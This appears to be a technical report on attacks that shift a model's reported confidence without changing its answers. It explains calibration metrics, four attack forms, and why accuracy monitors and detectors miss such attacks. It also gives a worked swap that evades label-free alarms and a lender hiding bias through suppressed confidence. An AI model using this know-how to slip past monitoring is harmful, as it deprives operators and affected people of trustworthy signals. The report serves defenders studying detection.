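# Why attacks on a model's confidence are harder to notice than attacks on its answers

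## Confidence, calibration and the three checks a defender can run

A classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "will repay" or "will default" for a loan application. Most classifiers also output a confidence, a number that should equal the probability that the answer is correct. Language models can give a confidence too, either as probabilities over possible answers or in words ("I am 90 per cent sure").

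People and other programs act on a model's confidence score. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give two examples in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A self-driving car should rely on its other sensors when its vision network is unsure about an obstacle, and a diagnostic system should pass doubtful cases to a doctor. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) similarly says in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a model should signal "I don't know" when it cannot answer correctly.

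A misclassification attack makes a model give a wrong answer, while a confidence attack changes the model's reported confidence and leaves its answers alone. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, call confidence attacks "insidious and hard to detect", and other researchers agree, mostly because the most common warning sign, a fall in accuracy, is absent. Whether the attacks are hard to detect depends on what the defender checks and what data the defender has.

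### From scores to confidence

For an input, a classifier with K classes computes one raw score per class, z(1) to z(K). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

Softmax exponentiates each class's score, which makes it positive, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence, here 0.67.

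The answer depends only on which score is largest, while the confidence depends on how far ahead it is. Halving all three scores lowers the confidence to 0.51 and doubling them raises it to 0.87, but the answer stays the same. Engineers use this operation, called temperature scaling, to correct overconfident models by dividing every score by one number, the temperature. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) proves that no other linear rescaling of the scores keeps the order of the classes. *GateDrain* (2026) studies a system in which a small model on a device passes uncertain inputs to a bigger one in the cloud. There, a temperature of about 2.13 cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 14.8% to 2.3% without changing any of the model's answers. A confidence attack also changes the confidence without changing the answers, but its purpose is to make the confidence less accurate.

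### Calibration

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, as Guo and colleagues put it, 80 should be correct. Formally, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

Nobody can check this on a single case. A wrong answer given with confidence 0.8 proves nothing, since a perfectly calibrated model gets one in five of those wrong. The usual remedy is to sort many answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a lender's model has predicted "will repay" for 100 applicants, and that somebody later finds out what all 100 did:

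| Confidence | Applicants | Average confidence | Repaid | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 42 | 0.84 | −0.11 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, ignoring their sign and weighting each bin b by its share of the n answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (n(b)/n) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

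The lender's ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.08. Signed ECE is the same sum without the absolute value, which is −0.06 here. This report follows the convention in *Temperature Scaling Attack Disrupting Model Confidence in Federated Learning* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026), where a negative value means overconfidence and a positive one means underconfidence.

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) points out that errors in opposite directions cancel in signed ECE. For example, suppose a model gives half its answers at confidence 0.6 and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half at confidence 0.9 and gets 70% right. Its signed ECE is 0.2/2 − 0.2/2 = 0, but its ECE is 0.2. This happens because the bins' weighted signed gaps always add up to overall accuracy minus average confidence (for the lender, 0.75 − 0.81). It is therefore sensible to report both figures, or to split the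 error into an overconfident and an underconfident part, as *V-ECE* (2026) does for two-class problems.

Models can be badly calibrated without any attacker, so an auditor who finds overconfidence can't conclude from that alone that a model was attacked. Guo and colleagues compared a small network of an older design with a 110-layer one on the same image task. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy.

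### Acting only on confident answers

Selective prediction means accepting an answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold θ, and deferring the rest to a person, a bigger model or a slower procedure. Two quantities describe the result:

coverage(θ) = accepted answers / all answers

selective risk(θ) = wrong accepted answers / accepted answers

With a threshold of 0.9, the lender in the table funds 50 applicants, of whom 8 default, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is 16%. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raises coverage to 80% and risk to 21%. The risk-coverage curve plots this trade-off for every threshold. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) shows the curve for a real image classifier that was right about 95% of the time. The classifier's most confident 80% of answers were right 99.5% of the time.

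The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) condenses the curve into its mean height. If r(k) is the error rate among the k most confident answers, then

AURC = [r(1) + r(2) + … + r(n)] / n

and lower is better. Take four answers, one of them wrong. If the wrong one has the lowest confidence, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and AURC is 0.06. If it has the highest, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and AURC is 0.52. Accuracy is 75% in both cases. Deferring answers in random order would give 0.25 on average, the plain error rate, a baseline that *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses.

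The example also illustrates a criticism made in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), that AURC gives too much weight to errors at the very top of the ranking. AURC depends only on the ranking, so an attack that raised every confidence but kept the order would leave AURC unchanged, however large the ECE became.

### How an attacker moves confidence

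Most of the attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberate change that has a large effect on the model's output. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x and keeps its size below a limit ε, called the perturbation budget (‖δ‖ < ε). For images, ε is often the most that any one pixel value may change. One budget that Galil and El-Yaniv tried was 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is little more than one of the 255 steps in pixel value in an ordinary digital image.

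An attacker with white-box access knows the model's structure and parameters and can calculate which change to the input moves the confidence fastest. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, though papers differ on what those outputs include. Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box attacker sees only answers, and so computes the perturbation on a set of substitute models, hoping it will also work on the target model. The black-box attacker of Obadinma and colleagues also sees the probabilities, so can try random changes one after another and keep those that shift the confidence in the intended direction without altering the answer.

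Obadinma and colleagues distinguish four forms of attack. Write k for the class that the model chose before the attack.

- An overconfidence attack makes 1 − p(k) as small as possible.
- An underconfidence attack shrinks the lead of p(k) over the runner-up until the two are nearly level.
- A maximum miscalibration attack raises confidence on wrong answers and lowers it on right ones.
- A random confidence attack draws a target between 1/K and 1 for each input and pushes the confidence towards it. The resulting values look less extreme than those of the other forms, and mean almost nothing.

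Only maximum miscalibration attacks require the attacker to know which answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv, who propose an attack of this kind, concede that this requirement is a disadvantage at large scale, though the attacker could use another accurate model's answers in place of the correct ones.

Attacks that raise a model's confidence cause different harm from attacks that lower it. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, class overconfidence attacks as threats to a system's integrity and underconfidence attacks as threats to its availability. In their example of an overconfidence attack, a crowd-counting tool undercounts in bad light and reports the figure as reliable, so the police trust it. They also describe an underconfidence attack that makes a doctor re-examine tumour images the software had read correctly.

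Attackers can distort a model's confidence without changing its inputs. Lee and colleagues study attackers who do this as participants in a shared training process.

### The same answers, or only the same accuracy

Studies of confidence attacks differ in how strictly they hold the answers fixed. Galil and El-Yaniv, like Obadinma and colleagues, discard any perturbation that changes the model's answer, so their attacks are answer-preserving. Lee and colleagues require only that accuracy stay within one or two per cent of its normal level, so their attacks are loosely accuracy-preserving. Ledda and colleagues impose no condition on the answers. The published labels are not a reliable guide to these differences. For example, *The Well-Tempered Classifier* uses "accuracy-preserving" for an operation that keeps every answer.

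Many of a model's answers can change while its accuracy stays the same. The best figures on this come from work that involves no attacker, in which language models are compressed so that they need fewer computing resources. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) covers 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original. The two accuracies were exactly equal in 145 of them, but in half of those, more than 7% of the answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 17% of the answers had changed from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right, though equal numbers can easily be a coincidence on a test that short. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls such changes flips.

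A defender who has kept a model's earlier answers can rerun the same questions and count how many answers changed, without knowing the correct ones. This comparison may reveal an attack that preserves only the model's accuracy, since individual answers can still change, but it won't detect one that preserves every answer.

### Three checks and the data they need

Accuracy monitoring tracks the share of answers that are correct. It needs the true label for a sample of cases and does not use the model's confidence.

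A detector checks one input at a time, using either the input itself or the model's internal response to it. It doesn't need the input's true label, but its makers usually have to fit it beforehand on examples of clean and tampered inputs. Companies sell this kind of protection as an "AI firewall".

A calibration audit compares confidence with outcomes over many cases, for instance by computing ECE. It needs the confidence and true label for each case, enough cases to fill the bins, and cases of the kind the attacker has affected. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit on a labelled reference dataset to find models whose confidence somebody has suppressed for certain groups of people, and the dataset has to include those groups. If the attacker alters live inputs and leaves the model alone, the model's accuracy and calibration on a stored reference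 set won't change, so the auditor needs labels for live traffic.

A calibration audit needs more labelled data than an accuracy check because it has to divide the labels among several bins. Lee and colleagues argue that operators typically monitor only accuracy or loss because representative labelled data are rarely available once a system is in use. That explanation is incomplete, because monitoring accuracy also requires labels, and an operator who has them can check calibration too if they stored the model's confidences with its answers. The usual training loss also depends on the probability the model gave to the true class, so it changes when confidence changes.

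### The loan company

Galil and El-Yaniv illustrate the claim that attacks on confidence are harder to notice with a company that lends to the applicants whose repayment its model predicts with the highest confidence. An attacker wants to bankrupt the company by getting it to lend to people who will default. The company knows of the danger, so it monitors the model's accuracy and subscribes to an AI firewall.

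They argue that both checks would catch a misclassification attack but miss theirs. Accuracy does not fall, because no answer changes. The perturbation is harder for the firewall to detect, because it can be smaller when it does not have to push an input over the boundary between two classes. They add that a misclassified applicant who got past the firewall might land just across the boundary, with low confidence, and so still get no loan. Their attacker also does not need to know who will default, because raising confidence on every "approve" and lowering it on every "disapprove" is enough.

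The point about firewalls was a conjecture when they made it. They did not test their attack against any detector, and their experiments used photographs, not loan applications.

The point about accuracy holds if the company learns how all its applicants would have behaved, but a real lender learns this only about the people it lends to. If a perfect maximum miscalibration attack moved all 25 future defaulters among the table's 100 applicants to the top of the ranking, the model would still be right about 75 of the 100. However, the company, which still funds the 50 applicants the model is most confident about, would see 25 defaults instead of 8. A lender that counted its bad loans would almost certainly notice the increase, but only as the loans went bad, when the money was already gone.

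Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which even that late signal is missing, because the lender is the attacker. The lender lowers the model's confidence for applicants from a group it does not want, then sends them into a long review as "uncertain" cases instead of refusing them openly. Applicants who give up never receive a loan, so there is no repayment record to show that the model judged them correctly. An outside auditor with its own labelled cases can still compare confidence with outcomes. To stop the lender from submitting invented confidences, Rabanser and colleagues add a cryptographic proof that the figures come from the model in use. The lender can supply this proof without revealing the model.

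## What keeping the answer unchanged guarantees

### Monitors that use only answers and labels

Accuracy and the error rate for each class depend only on the model's answers and the true labels. The same is true of the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the model gave each answer to cases of each true class. An answer-preserving attack changes neither the answers nor the labels, so all these figures stay the same.

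Checking more cases does not help an accuracy monitor detect an attack that changes only the model's confidence. More cases usually make a monitor more sensitive, because chance variation averages out and a real effect remains, but this kind of attack has no effect on accuracy. If the monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of normal days, it will also raise an alarm on 1% of days with an attack, however many cases it checks.

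*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) uses invented data to show that accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. Suppose a two-class model always gives the same answer with confidence 0.5, and is always right. Its accuracy is 1 and its ECE is 0.5. Raising its confidence to 1 leaves its accuracy at 1 but lowers its ECE to 0.

This matters for certified models, which come with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change the answer. The proof rules out misclassification attacks below that size, but the model's confidence can still change. It even makes attacking the confidence easier, since every perturbation within the limit preserves the answer. Emde and colleagues therefore argue that safety-critical systems need guarantees on calibration as well.

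If an attack leaves every answer unchanged, figures computed from all the answers, such as overall accuracy, stay the same. Accuracy among accepted answers can still change, because confidence determines which answers are accepted. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer questions about pictures, while keeping every answer byte-for-byte identical. Half the answers in their test pool were right, so accepting all of them would have given an accuracy of 0.5. For one model, accepting only answers above a confidence threshold raised accuracy among accepted answers to 0.744, but under attack it fell to 0.182.

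The argument also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked some models that randomly switch off parts of the network and average the results of several passes. Under attack, accuracy on 50,000 images changed by up to 0.14 percentage points, sometimes upwards. A monitor would struggle to distinguish such changes from the model's own randomness, because averaging 30 passes instead of 10 changed one model's accuracy by 0.21 points without any attack.

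Not every attacker wants to stay hidden. According to Emde and colleagues, operators of safety-critical systems monitor calibration, so an attacker could make the calibration figures bad enough that the operator withdraws the model.

### When only the accuracy stays the same

An accuracy-preserving attack has a weaker guarantee. If b of n answers change from right to wrong and h change from wrong to right, then

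change in accuracy = (h − b)/n

which is zero whenever h equals b, however large both are. Some of the compressed models described earlier are examples. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two models on the same questions, is no help here because it only asks whether b and h differ. If 34 answers change in each direction, for example, it finds no evidence of a difference (p = 1).

Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can easily come close to cancelling by chance. In the median comparison in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, 12% of answers changed between right and wrong. If each change is equally likely to go either way, accuracy on a test of 1,000 questions will typically shift by about √(0.12/1000), or 1.1 percentage points. Lee and colleagues would still count an attack with that effect as preserving accuracy. Fewer changes can cancel in a very accurate model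 because it has few wrong answers to correct. At 95% accuracy, at most 5% of answers can become right, so at most 5% can become wrong without lowering accuracy.

Other figures based on the same labels can still reveal such an attack. Suppose the lender's model starts approving ten applicants it used to refuse, five who will repay and five who will default. Accuracy stays the same, but the confusion matrix shows five more approved defaulters.

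### The distance to the decision boundary

In the loan example, Galil and El-Yaniv argue that a confidence attack can use smaller perturbations because it doesn't have to cross the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. They add that a confidence attack does some damage as soon as it moves one wrong answer above one right answer in the confidence ranking, whereas a misclassification attack fails entirely if it stops short of the boundary.

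With two classes, the argument reduces to one number. Call the chosen class's lead over the other class the margin, m = z(1) − z(2). Softmax then gives

confidence = 1 / [1 + exp(−m)]

and the answer flips when m falls below 0. Take an input with a margin of 2, and so a confidence of 0.88:

| Attacker's goal | New margin | Change in margin | Compared with a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence to 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
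| Lower confidence to 0.62 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 75% |
| Lower confidence to 0.51 | 0.04 | 1.96 | 98% |
| Flip the answer | just below 0 | 2.00 | 100% |
| Raise confidence to 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.94 | 47% |
| Raise confidence to 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.60 | 130% |
| Raise confidence to 0.999 | 6.91 | 4.91 | 245% |

For small perturbations, the margin changes roughly in proportion to perturbation size, so the last column also roughly shows how large a perturbation each goal requires.

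Lowering the confidence always takes a smaller perturbation than flipping the answer, although the difference almost vanishes as the confidence approaches 0.5. Raising the confidence moves the input away from the decision boundary, so the distance to the boundary doesn't limit the perturbation, and the required perturbation grows without bound as the confidence approaches 1. It is larger than the perturbation needed for a flip once the new margin is more than twice the old one.

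This affects unsure answers most. An answer with confidence 0.6 has a margin of 0.41, and raising its confidence to 0.9 takes a change of 1.79, more than four times the change needed to flip the answer. Wrong answers often have low confidence, and theirs is the confidence an overconfidence attacker most wants to raise.

An experiment by Obadinma and colleagues is consistent with this. They took images that a model classified with a confidence of about 0.9 and counted the queries their black-box attack needed to move that confidence by 0.1. On one image task, lowering a convolutional network's confidence took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it took 36.5. For a vision transformer, a newer design, the averages were 20 and 884. However, queries measure the attacker's effort, not the size of the perturbation.

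The geometric argument is strongest when the attacker only wants to change how answers rank by confidence. Suppose a right answer has confidence 0.62 and a wrong one 0.58, which correspond to margins of 0.49 and 0.32. Lowering the first margin by 0.09 and raising the second by the same amount swaps their order, whereas flipping the right answer would take a shift of 0.49.

Even so, the argument concerns only the smallest perturbation that would work, and attackers may use larger ones. Galil and El-Yaniv's algorithm starts with the full budget and halves the perturbation only if the answer has changed. Obadinma and colleagues adapted an existing misclassification attack and kept its default budget. The size of the perturbations used in practice therefore has to be measured.

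### How much damage is possible at a fixed accuracy

Fixing the accuracy puts only a loose limit on miscalibration. Let q be the accuracy and K the number of classes. The confidence in the chosen answer cannot be more than 1. Nor can it be less than 1/K, since it is the largest of K probabilities that add up to 1. A maximum miscalibration attack pushes the two groups of answers to opposite ends of this range:

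- Wrong answers, a share 1 − q of the total, go to confidence 1. Their accuracy is 0, so the gap is 1 and they contribute 1 − q to the ECE.
- Right answers, a share q, go to confidence 1/K. Their accuracy is 1, so the gap is 1 − 1/K and they contribute q(1 − 1/K).

Together this gives the bound that Obadinma and colleagues prove:

maximum ECE = (1 − q) + q(1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K

For a model with ten classes and 90% accuracy, the two terms are 0.10 and 0.81, so the maximum ECE is 0.91. The model could have had an ECE of 0 before the attack, and an accuracy monitor would show 90% both before and after.

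A way of writing the ECE that Emde and colleagues use makes it clear why no other arrangement can be worse. Let c(i) be 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p(i) be its confidence. Then

ECE = (1/n) × sum over bins of | sum of c(i) − p(i) within the bin |

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so the ECE cannot exceed the average of |c(i) − p(i)|. Each term in that average is at most 1 for a wrong answer and 1 − 1/K for a right one.

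The ECE reaches the bound only if right and wrong answers fall into different bins, because gaps of opposite sign cancel within a bin. Obadinma and colleagues assume bins one percentage point wide, which is easily narrow enough to separate them. If all the answers in the example shared one bin, their average confidence would be 0.19 and the ECE would be 0.90 − 0.19 = 0.71. Some researchers use bins that each hold the same number of answers. With 1,000 answers in 15 such bins, one bin would contain about 33 wrong and 33 right answers, and the ECE would be 0.85.

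An attacker can approach a confidence of 1/K but not quite reach it, because at that point all K classes tie. The attack by Rabanser and colleagues therefore trains the model to keep the true class slightly ahead. The target probabilities are ε + (1 − ε)/K for the true class and (1 − ε)/K for each of the others, where ε is the size of the lead, not a perturbation budget. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, these are 0.19 and 0.09.

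Attacks that only raise confidence or only lower it cannot produce as large an ECE as attacks that do both. Raising every confidence to 1 gives an ECE of 1 − q, and lowering every confidence to 1/K gives q − 1/K. In the ten-class example these are 0.1 and 0.8. An overconfidence attack on an accurate model therefore cannot produce a large ECE, although users can no longer use confidence to identify mistakes when every confidence is 1.

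The bound takes no account of how far a small perturbation can move the confidence. On the task where a bound of 0.99 applied to their convolutional network, Obadinma and colleagues reached an ECE of 0.61. Emde and colleagues analyse the case where the answers are fixed and each confidence can move only between a lower limit l(i) and an upper limit u(i). They use the Brier score, here the average squared difference between c(i) and p(i), and prove that its exact worst value is

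(1/n) × [sum over right answers of (1 − l(i))² + sum over wrong answers of u(i)²]

For example, suppose a right answer has confidence 0.70 and can move between 0.60 and 0.75, while a wrong answer has confidence 0.60 and can move between 0.55 and 0.65. The Brier score starts at 0.225. In the worst case, the right answer's confidence falls to 0.60 and the wrong one's rises to 0.65, which raises the score to 0.291.

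The same choice does not produce the worst ECE. With bins 0.1 wide, both answers fall into the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, and their gaps of +0.40 and −0.65 largely cancel, leaving an ECE of 0.125. If the attacker instead lowers the wrong answer's confidence to 0.59, that answer moves to the bin below and the ECE rises to 0.495. Finding the worst ECE therefore involves choosing a bin for each answer. Emde and colleagues do this with a numerical search, which gives an approximate value, not a proven limit.

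An attacker who owns the model is not limited by a perturbation budget. Rabanser and colleagues prove that the owner can add neurons that recognise inputs in a chosen region, such as applicants within certain ranges of age and income, and add fixed amounts to their class scores. Outputs for everybody else stay the same. For example, adding 0, 0.9 and 1.8 to scores of 2, 1 and 0 lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.37 without changing the answer. However, every input in the region receives the same additions, so the answer could flip for an applicant whose top class had a smaller lead, and finer control requires more neurons.

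### What one case can reveal

A reviewer can often recognise a wrong answer from a single case, such as a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. If an attack instead lowers the model's confidence in "stop sign" from 0.95 to 0.60, the reviewer sees no clear error, because the answer is still correct and a correct answer is compatible with either confidence. Learning that the answer was right favours 0.95 over 0.60 as the true probability by a factor of only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6.

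This difference between the two kinds of attack is smaller at extreme confidences. In a well-calibrated model, only one in a thousand answers with confidence 0.999 is wrong, so even one such error is suspicious. Attacks that raise the confidence of wrong answers can produce such errors. Obadinma and colleagues cite user studies in which a few confidently wrong answers were enough to damage people's trust in a system. Right answers with low confidence also reduced trust, but by less. But users who lose trust may not have discovered an attack, since models also make overconfident mistakes when no one is attacking them.

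A flipped answer does not prove an attack either, because a model that is right 75% of the time makes many mistakes without being attacked. A lender may also wait years to find out which of its approvals were mistakes. But once the truth is known, the reviewer of a flipped answer has a definite error to investigate.

A defender can still challenge a model's confidences. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) acknowledges that nobody can observe the probability of an event that happens only once. But it proves that if two models disagree substantially about such probabilities, data can show that at least one of them is wrong and can be used to improve it. Suppose a defender keeps a backup model and finds 100 answers to which the main model gives a confidence of 0.60 and the backup 0.95. If 94 of those answers turn out to be right, the main model's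 confidence is clearly too low for the group. This test requires the outcomes of many cases, and it does not identify which of the 100 confidences an attacker changed. It also works only if the attack did not shift the backup model's confidence in the same way.

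## What shows up without labels, and how much data calibration needs

An operator who has the labels to monitor accuracy can also check calibration, provided they stored the model's confidences. So if these operators miss confidence attacks, it may be because they aren't in the habit of checking calibration, rather than because they lack the information to do so.

### What operators collect and what they compute

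Lee and colleagues cite no evidence for their statement that operators typically monitor only accuracy or loss. The closest evidence is *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 91 people in 11 countries who work on machine-learning systems. Of these, 77% monitored their systems in use. They tracked performance using accuracy, precision, recall and similar metrics, and the data they collected for this included predictions, true labels and confidence scores. Those three are enough for a calibration audit, but the survey's summary of what respondents measure doesn't mention calibration. Respondents also complained little about missing labels, and Naveed and colleagues conclude that these were not a major concern.

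The survey is weak evidence on this point. Respondents described their monitoring in their own words, so some may check calibration without mentioning it. The summary also pools all the answers, so the respondents who store confidences may not be the ones who have labels. Only 34% of respondents answered the question about difficulties. Naveed and colleagues summarise an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in use had no monitoring. An operator who monitors nothing will miss a misclassification attack too.

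The US standards agency NIST held three workshops on monitoring in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), describes a field without agreed metrics, in which operators are often unsure what to measure. One anonymous workshop participant called the recording of uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored", but may have meant the uncertainty of monitoring results in general.

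Developers' own test reports are the clearest sign that calibration goes unreported out of habit, because a developer who publishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark must have the correct answers. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the reports that ten developers published with their language models after GPT-4. The GPT-4 report included calibration curves, but none of the later reports gave a calibration figure. The review ends with GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, so it leaves out the newest models. Developers may also measure calibration without publishing it, and for free-form text they first have to decide what counts as the model's confidence. Hu and colleagues want every benchmark report to give ECE or a similar figure beside accuracy, and they cite the leaderboard of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of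 very hard questions, as a step in that direction.

This suggests that operators miss attacks on confidence more out of habit than for lack of information, at least when they have labels. When labels are missing or arrive years late, operators can't monitor accuracy either, so misclassification attacks are just as hard to notice.

### Alarms that need no labels

An attack that only raises or only lowers confidence changes several things an operator can see without labels. These include the average confidence, the histogram of confidences (how many answers fall in each range) and the share of cases that go to review.

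Take a model that gives 60% of its answers with confidence 0.9 and 40% with confidence 0.65. Its average confidence is 0.80 and the variance is 0.015. Suppose the defender accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real change. For a known starting average, the usual formula for the number of cases is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / change²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that belong to those two percentages. A change of 0.05 in average confidence then takes 7.84 × 0.015 / 0.0025, or about 47 cases, and nobody has to label them.

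A longer review queue is a less precise sign of an attack, but people notice it without doing any statistics. If the operator accepts only the answers with confidence 0.9, reviewers receive the other 40 of every 100. An underconfidence attack that pushes one in six accepted answers below the threshold raises that number to 50, which is a quarter more work.

Attacks that move confidence in both directions can also set off these alarms. A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence on right answers, and an accurate model gives many more right answers than wrong ones, so its average confidence falls. In one experiment by Obadinma and colleagues, it fell from 0.92 to 0.50.

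Many of the operators surveyed by Naveed and colleagues already check their input data for changes of this kind. A common tool, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, compares two distributions at the point where they differ most, and would work just as well on confidences. But confidence also shifts for innocent reasons, such as harder cases, a new camera or a model update. Respondents complained of false alarms and the fatigue they cause. An operator can see from a shift in confidence that something has changed, but needs labels to find out whether the new confidences are wrong.

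### A swap that leaves the histogram unchanged

An attacker can avoid every alarm based on these totals by moving confidences from one answer to another. Suppose the model in the example is perfectly calibrated, so that 54 of the 60 answers with confidence 0.9 are right, as are 26 of the 40 with confidence 0.65. Of the 20 wrong answers, 6 have the high confidence and 14 the low one. The attacker raises those 14 to 0.9 and lowers 14 right answers from 0.9 to 0.65:

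| Confidence | Answers | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60 | 54 | 40 |
| 0.65 | 40 | 26 | 40 |

Accuracy is still 80%, average confidence is still 0.80, the histogram is the same and 40 cases still go to review. But 20 of the 60 accepted answers are now wrong instead of 6, and ECE has risen from 0 to

0.6 × |40/60 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |40/40 − 0.65| = 0.14 + 0.14 = 0.28

Signed ECE stays at 0.

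To do this, the attacker must know which answers are wrong and control 28 of the 100 inputs. Some of the changes are also large. In a two-class problem, raising confidence from 0.65 to 0.9 takes about two and a half times the change in margin that would flip the answer.

An attacker who doesn't know which answers are right can still do part of the damage by shuffling the confidences at random. This again leaves the histogram unchanged. About 80% of the answers in each group are now right, so on average 12 accepted answers are wrong instead of 6, and ECE is about 0.12.

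Some operators would notice the full swap without computing calibration. Respondents told Naveed and colleagues that they track AUC-ROC, among other figures. In a two-class problem, this is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it depends on the order of the scores as well as on the labels. If the example has two classes, with cases and errors split evenly between them, the swap lowers AUC-ROC from 0.86 to 0.72.

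Review also produces labels. Before the swap, reviewers find that the model was right in 65% of the 40 deferred cases, and afterwards they find it right every time. If the confidence of 0.65 were accurate, ten right answers in a row would have a probability of 0.65¹⁰, or 1.3%. This is a strong signal, but an operator could easily take it as good news about the model rather than a sign of tampering.

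### How many labels the simple checks need

The simplest check with labels compares average confidence with accuracy. The defender scores each answer 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the model's confidence. For a model that is right about 80% of the time, these differences have a standard deviation of roughly 0.4. Detecting a gap of 5 percentage points with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level therefore takes about 500 labelled cases (7.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025).

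Detecting a fall in accuracy from a known 80% to 75% takes the same number, because the scores (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) have a standard deviation of 0.4, so this calibration check needs no more data than the accuracy check. Without labels, a defender would notice a 5-point shift in average confidence about ten times sooner than they would notice a 5-point fall in accuracy with labels. A crude attack that pushes confidence in one direction can therefore be easier to notice than a misclassification attack.

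The swap does not show up in any total that an operator can see without labels. Comparing the two averages does not reveal it either, since both stay at 0.80. Labeling a small sample of accepted answers and counting the errors usually does. In a sample of 20, the defender should expect 2 errors before the attack and 6 or 7 after it. An alarm that goes off at 5 or more errors will sound for 4% of samples without an attack and 85% of samples with one.

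### Why ECE needs more

The error rate among accepted answers covers one threshold. ECE covers the whole range of confidences, and the price is that chance differences between confidence and accuracy push it upward. In a small bin, the accuracy will differ somewhat from the confidence even if the model is perfectly calibrated. ECE ignores the sign of these differences, so they add up instead of cancelling. With m answers in a bin and a standard deviation of 0.4, the average size of the difference is about

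0.8 × 0.4 / √m

where 0.8 is the average size of a standard normal variable. A perfectly calibrated model with 10 answers in each of 15 bins will therefore show an ECE of about 0.10. With 1,000 answers in each bin, or 15,000 labels in all, it will show about 0.01. An ECE of 0.10 computed from 150 labels is no evidence of miscalibration, let alone of an attack.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same effect in simulations. They took a hypothetical, perfectly calibrated model with confidences distributed like those of a real image classifier, and drew a million samples of 200 answers. ECE with 15 bins was systematically large even though the true error was zero. They also simulated how often a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects real miscalibration. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 labelled cases, and with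 fewer than 500 the error had to exceed 10% to be detected reliably. They measured error by the root-mean-square gap, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.

A defender can account for the upward bias with a simulation method called consistency resampling. It draws outcomes as if every confidence were exactly right, then computes ECE on them. Repeating this many times shows how large an ECE to expect from chance alone, and the defender treats only a larger value as a sign of miscalibration.

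Another remedy is to subtract the expected effect of chance. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *T-Cal*, do this with the squared gap. For a bin with m answers, let d be 1 or 0 minus the confidence, as before. The corrected value is

(average of d)² − (sum of d²) / m²

In a perfectly calibrated model this is 0 on average. After the swap it is 0.050 for the 60 confident answers and 0.119 for the other 40. Weighting these by group size and taking the square root gives an error of 0.28. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) showed that a correction of this kind reduces the number of labels needed, because the remaining errors in different bins are independent and partly cancel. If the model is miscalibrated, the formula above underestimates the squared gap by a fraction 1/m, or a tenth with 10 answers per bin. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration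 Error* (2024) corrects this by dividing by m − 1 instead of m at one step.

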